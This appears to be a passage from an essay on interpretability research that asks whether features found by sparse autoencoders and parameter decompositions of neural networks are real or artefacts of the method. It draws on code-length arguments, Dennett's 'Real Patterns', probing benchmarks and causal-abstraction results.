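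The second step follows from the first, but the network may also help determine the result. Researchers can check this by keeping the method fixed and changing the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so those features depended on the trained weights as well as on the SAE.

The argument fails at the third step. A walking map shows footpaths that a road atlas leaves out. What a map shows depends on its scale, but both maps depict the land. A smudge from the printing press, unlike the footpaths, is an artefact because it would appear whatever the land looked like.

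Two results that differ may describe the same thing at different levels of detail. If so, a researcher can work out one from the other without going back to the network. A researcher can do this exactly for the two dictionaries for concepts A and B, because each is a relabelling of the other's four states. When a broad feature splits into narrower ones, a researcher can recover it from them if at least one of them is active wherever the broad feature was.

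Different methods may give rival accounts of the same network. For example, InceptionV1 might handle the orientation of a curve as one continuous quantity, or it might have many separate detectors that happen to trace out a loop. These accounts can agree on every recorded activation and still predict different effects when someone damages part of the network, so compressing the same recordings further may not show which is right.

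The result may instead be a product of the method. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the clearest example, in which too strict a limit on the number of active features turned every feature into a mixture of known concepts.

The 58 per cent of features that dictionaries trained from two seeds do not share could include different axes for the same plane, rare concepts that only one dictionary had room for, and artefacts of the starting weights. The variation alone is not enough to tell these apart, so a researcher also needs a translation between the results, a control or an intervention.

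### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The worry about coding schemes would matter less if all reasonable codes gave nearly the same lengths. A theorem about the most general codes appears to promise this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. It depends on the programming language, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, restate the classical result that for any two universal languages

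|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

where *c* depends on the two languages and not on *x*. A universal language is one that can express any computation. If Alice has a short program in one language and Bob's computer runs only the other, she can send an interpreter followed by her program. Suppose the longer of the two interpreters takes a million bits. The two complexities then never differ by more than a million bits, which is negligible for a recording of a trillion bits.

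The codes for dictionaries are not universal, and the differences between their lengths grow with the data. Take the two hypothetical SAEs from earlier, one with 65 active features out of 25,000 and one with 50 out of a million. The wide SAE's code is 58 bits per token shorter if Alice lists the names of the active features, but the narrow SAE's code is 30 bits per token shorter if she sends one number for the whole set. Switching codes shifts the comparison by 88 bits per token, or 88 million bits over a million tokens. An interpreter would remove the discrepancy, but a code that consists of feature names and coefficients cannot include one.

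Switching to a universal language would make the ranking less sensitive to the code, partly by removing the differences the ranking is supposed to measure. If two short programs can translate the active features of one dictionary into those of another and back, the shortest descriptions of the two sets of features differ in length by no more than about the length of the longer program. For concepts A and B, each program is a table with four lines. The theorem therefore limits how much the length of the best description can change, but it gives researchers no basis for choosing between equivalent descriptions, which is what they want to use code length for.

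In practice, we also can't reliably interpret small differences in code length. Li's dictionaries from different seeds had code lengths within 2 per cent of each other. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a gap between two particular codes may only mean that one is a worse approximation of it. This applies even to a gap of 20 bits per token, which would exceed any constant with enough tokens and so could matter if it were between true Kolmogorov complexities.

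Finzi and colleagues add that the theorem ignores computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but if the generator is secure, no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish it from coin tosses. They therefore define information for observers with limited computing power, and estimate the structural part of it from the area under a learner's loss curve, much as others estimated the model part of the online code. The result then depends on the computing budget chosen for the observer, and the theorem does not cover that choice.

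### Real features, imperfectly recovered

One reply to the argument from variation is that true features would also produce this kind of variation. If a network has far more concepts than a dictionary has entries, each dictionary can contain only some of them, and which ones it contains will depend on its width and training data. Peng and colleagues derived testable predictions from this reply. If the wider dictionaries had discarded nearly everything the narrow ones learned, that would have been evidence against their theory.

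They explain the pressure towards shared features by comparing a dictionary of features to a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word as long as the two always appear together. To describe a tree on its own, however, the speaker would need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", and would have to use both. With "tree" and "sidewalk" instead, the vocabulary would still have two words, but a lone tree would need only one. Peng and colleagues point out that human languages overlap heavily in the concepts they have words for, such as "river", "knee" and "to drink".

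The theory also fits much of the evidence on seeds. Any nearly optimal dictionary should contain the most common concepts, so dictionaries trained from two seeds should share these and differ on the rarer ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less often. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for citations of Supreme Court cases that made sense but had no match in the other seed. It could represent a real concept that only one dictionary had room for.

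One reason for caution is that the theory assumes activations are sparse sums of single directions. Peng and colleagues say that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that such features exist, and that a reader might even take so strong a conclusion as evidence against the assumption. *Structuring Sparsity* instead assumes that activations are sums of points on low-dimensional shapes, and it also presents this as a hypothesis. A second reason is that, as Hindupur and colleagues argued, each design tends to find the geometry it assumes.

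The theory is also hard to refute, because its guarantee holds only if the researcher allows a suitable number of active features. When features fail to persist, a defender can say that this number was wrong, and nobody knows the right number for a real network. Still, the theory's predictions succeeded at several widths, which is evidence for it because the training procedure did not require dictionaries of different widths to share so many features.

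Languages have matching words for "river" but divide up colours differently. Russian, for example, has two basic words for what English calls blue. It would be odd to call one language's colour words true and the other's artefacts.

### Real relative to a description

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns", about whether beliefs are real, proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the bit map, the plain list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a set of pictures of the same striped pattern with different amounts of noise. Describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes less space than listing every dot, until there is so much noise that the list of exceptions makes the description as long as the bit map.

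Two people can see different patterns in the same data and both be right. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series, each relying on a different pattern and allowing for a different rate of errors. If both patterns are real, both make money, and there may be no further fact about which pattern is the true one.

This answer applies to many rows in the table. A dictionary of 768 features and one of 98,304 could both be real descriptions of GPT-2's activations, one coarser than the other. Training with two different seeds could produce different but equally efficient descriptions. The features would still not be arbitrary, because a random set of directions would generally not shorten the code.

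The test is also stricter than it looks. Take the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, which explains 93 per cent of the variance. If the variance is spread evenly over 768 directions both before and after, removing 93 per cent of it shortens the code for what is left by

(768 / 2) × log₂ (1 / 0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits per token

Listing the active features and their coefficients takes 1,405 bits, so the net saving is only 68 bits per token. At that rate, Alice needs about 2.3 million tokens before the saving offsets the 154 million bits for the decoder. The saving rises to about 370 bits per token if she identifies the whole active set with one number. A code that exploited any unevenness in the variance could save bits without using features at all. So it is not obvious that this dictionary describes a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, and the answer depends partly on the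 code for naming features.

Finding out which features a network uses requires a stricter test than Dennett's criterion. Untrained networks preserve some of the sparsity of the text they receive, so a dictionary could compress their activations by describing the text. That pattern would be real, but the network would not have learned it. The criterion would also count the mixed features "pet and cat" and "pet and dog" as real alongside "pet", because they can give the shortest code.

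Dennett's other main example was the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Small shapes called gliders move across the grid, and a person can predict what will happen by following them instead of calculating every cell. Finzi and colleagues use the same game to show how structure can depend on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply apply the rules, but one with less does better to learn about the gliders. A language model's features may likewise be a useful shortcut for people, who cannot follow every multiplication.

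### Compressing the network's mechanisms

Perhaps code length is the right test, but researchers have been wrong to apply it to activations. Activations depend on the input as well as the network, so a short description of them may mostly describe the input. The network's own contribution is in its weights, so Braun and colleagues look for a short description of the mechanisms that the network uses on each input. Lee Sharkey, one of Braun's co-authors, is also an author of *Interpretability as Compression*.

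Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into *C* low-rank components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the few most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

The ideal code length for one input, before the approximations that make training possible, is

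L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the active components

This closely resembles the formula for SAEs, L0 × (B + log₂ D). Naming a component takes log₂ C bits, and α is the number of bits for each of its ranks.

The value of α determines when two mechanisms count as one. Suppose there are 1,024 components, and two of them have rank one and are active equally often. Kept separate, each takes 10 + α bits whenever it is active. Merged, they take 10 + 2α bits whenever either is needed. Merging gives the shorter code if the second is active in more than a fraction 2α / (10 + 2α) of the cases where the first is. That threshold is 29 per cent for α = 2, 58 per cent for α = 7 and 76 per cent for α = 16. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that α sets the resolution of the decomposition. The precision of the code therefore affects the number of mechanisms, much as it affects the choice between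 dictionaries.

The method was tested on small networks with known mechanisms. One network stored 40 input features in ten dimensions. The learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.996, but were about 6 per cent too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. More components mixed functions in this way when the computation was spread over two layers. Training often required extensive tuning, which is a form of dependence on the method.

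Braun and colleagues argue that this approach should prevent feature splitting. When a layer applies a single linear map, an ordinary dictionary can describe its outputs with a growing number of increasingly narrow features. The number of weight components can't grow as freely, because the components have to add up to the layer's actual map.

Requiring the components to sum to the network's weights is not enough, as they show with a counterexample. Someone could invent a separate component for each task, unrelated to anything in the network, and add one last component to correct the total. Each task would then need only one component, as with the lookup table, but in the weights instead of the activations. To exclude this, they require that a researcher can remove the unused components partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. Their gradient estimates only approximate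 this test.

Later versions test this more directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces an input needs. It then partly switches off the others at random and checks the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

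Their decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with 205 needed for an average token. The team then repeated the training with room for between half and four times as many pieces. By a stricter definition of "in use", the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

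This is the best evidence so far that a description of a language model can stop growing even when the researcher allows it more room. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features levelled off only for some sparsity penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the number of pieces levelled off in every model they have decomposed, despite wide searches over the training settings. However, the pieces may differ even when their number stays constant, and that number also depends on how often a piece must be active to be counted.

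The decomposition is far from exact. When the team ran the model with only the pieces it supposedly needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. When an adversary chose which "unneeded" pieces to remove, the model's predictions changed moderately after 20 steps of search (a KL divergence of 0.83), but after 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to the adversary would be too strict, because it can exploit random interference between circuits, but they have no principled way to decide how much resistance is enough.

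Mixed features also reappear. The team describes a toy network with 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. Eight circuits that share the same source or target can merge into a single rank-one piece without changing the number of pieces needed per input, so that count gives no reason to separate them. In the language model, some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The team added a penalty on pieces that many inputs need, but they are not confident that it is the best choice.

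A more basic problem is that a short list of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of what the network does with them. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and say that how to measure the simplicity of a computation in general is still an open problem. Rank, for example, depends on how the weights are divided into layers, so the same computation may get a higher rank if it is spread over several layers, as Braun and colleagues note. Changing what is encoded brings the description closer to the mechanisms researchers care about, but they still have to choose how to encode it.

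### Features as tools

Some researchers would ask which features are useful rather than which are real, just as a chemist can use a ball-and-stick model without believing that molecules contain sticks. They would judge a dictionary by whether it helps them to detect a lie, find a mislabelled data set or change a model's behaviour, and compare it with the best method that doesn't use a dictionary. This test has the advantage of not depending on the coding scheme. Two dictionaries with different features could both pass it, so researchers wouldn't have to decide between them.

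SAEs have not done especially well by this standard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the original activations. They chose conditions in which good features ought to help: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. SAE features also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and faulty data sets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

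These results do not show that features are artefacts. A probe on the original activations can use everything in them, so it might match an SAE probe even if the SAE had found every true concept. Usefulness also depends on the available baselines, so a feature may stop being useful when someone invents a better one, even though the network has not changed. Researchers can use the criterion to decide whether to use a dictionary for a particular job, which is all that matters to many people, but not to determine whether the dictionary describes the network.

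Editing a model's weights by hand bears more directly on whether features are artefacts, because it tests whether a piece of the weights does what its description implies. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one such piece, and their model's predictions of emoticons changed as they had intended.

### Interventions need a limit too

Interventions can separate explanations that compress the activations equally well. If a feature is part of a mechanism, changing it should change the output in a predictable way. Li's experiments show that this test can add a lot of information, since many pairs of features with similar directions had different effects when he removed them. But the researcher must decide where in the activation to look before an intervention can test a feature, and a flexible enough search can find almost anything.

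Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts an activation into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The test then replaces those coordinates with their values from a second input, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

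Their theorem is that if the map can be any reversible function, such a map exists for every algorithm and every network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
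- The network solves the task.

Roughly, because the activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and select an activation that produces it, so the network only has to pass the answer on.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also succeeded with networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order of the names. A powerful non-linear map scored 100 per cent on language models with random weights. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

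The linear map's score tracked the model's real ability much more closely, which is a reason to prefer it. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too. A network that stores a variable in a non-linear form would also fail a linear test, even if it always used that variable.

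This is the argument Hewitt and Liang had with Pimentel and colleagues about how powerful a probe should be, in a new setting. Pimentel also co-wrote the new paper, which concludes that the debate never produced a principled balance between accuracy and complexity. It lists MDL probes among the attempts to find one. It recommends deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly.

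In another experiment, the non-linear map scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. It had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find their order, which suggests that a limit on complexity should exclude such maps. The length of an online code for the map would reflect how many examples it needed, as it does for a probe that memorises control tags, but it would reveal this failure only if later blocks of data contained new names.
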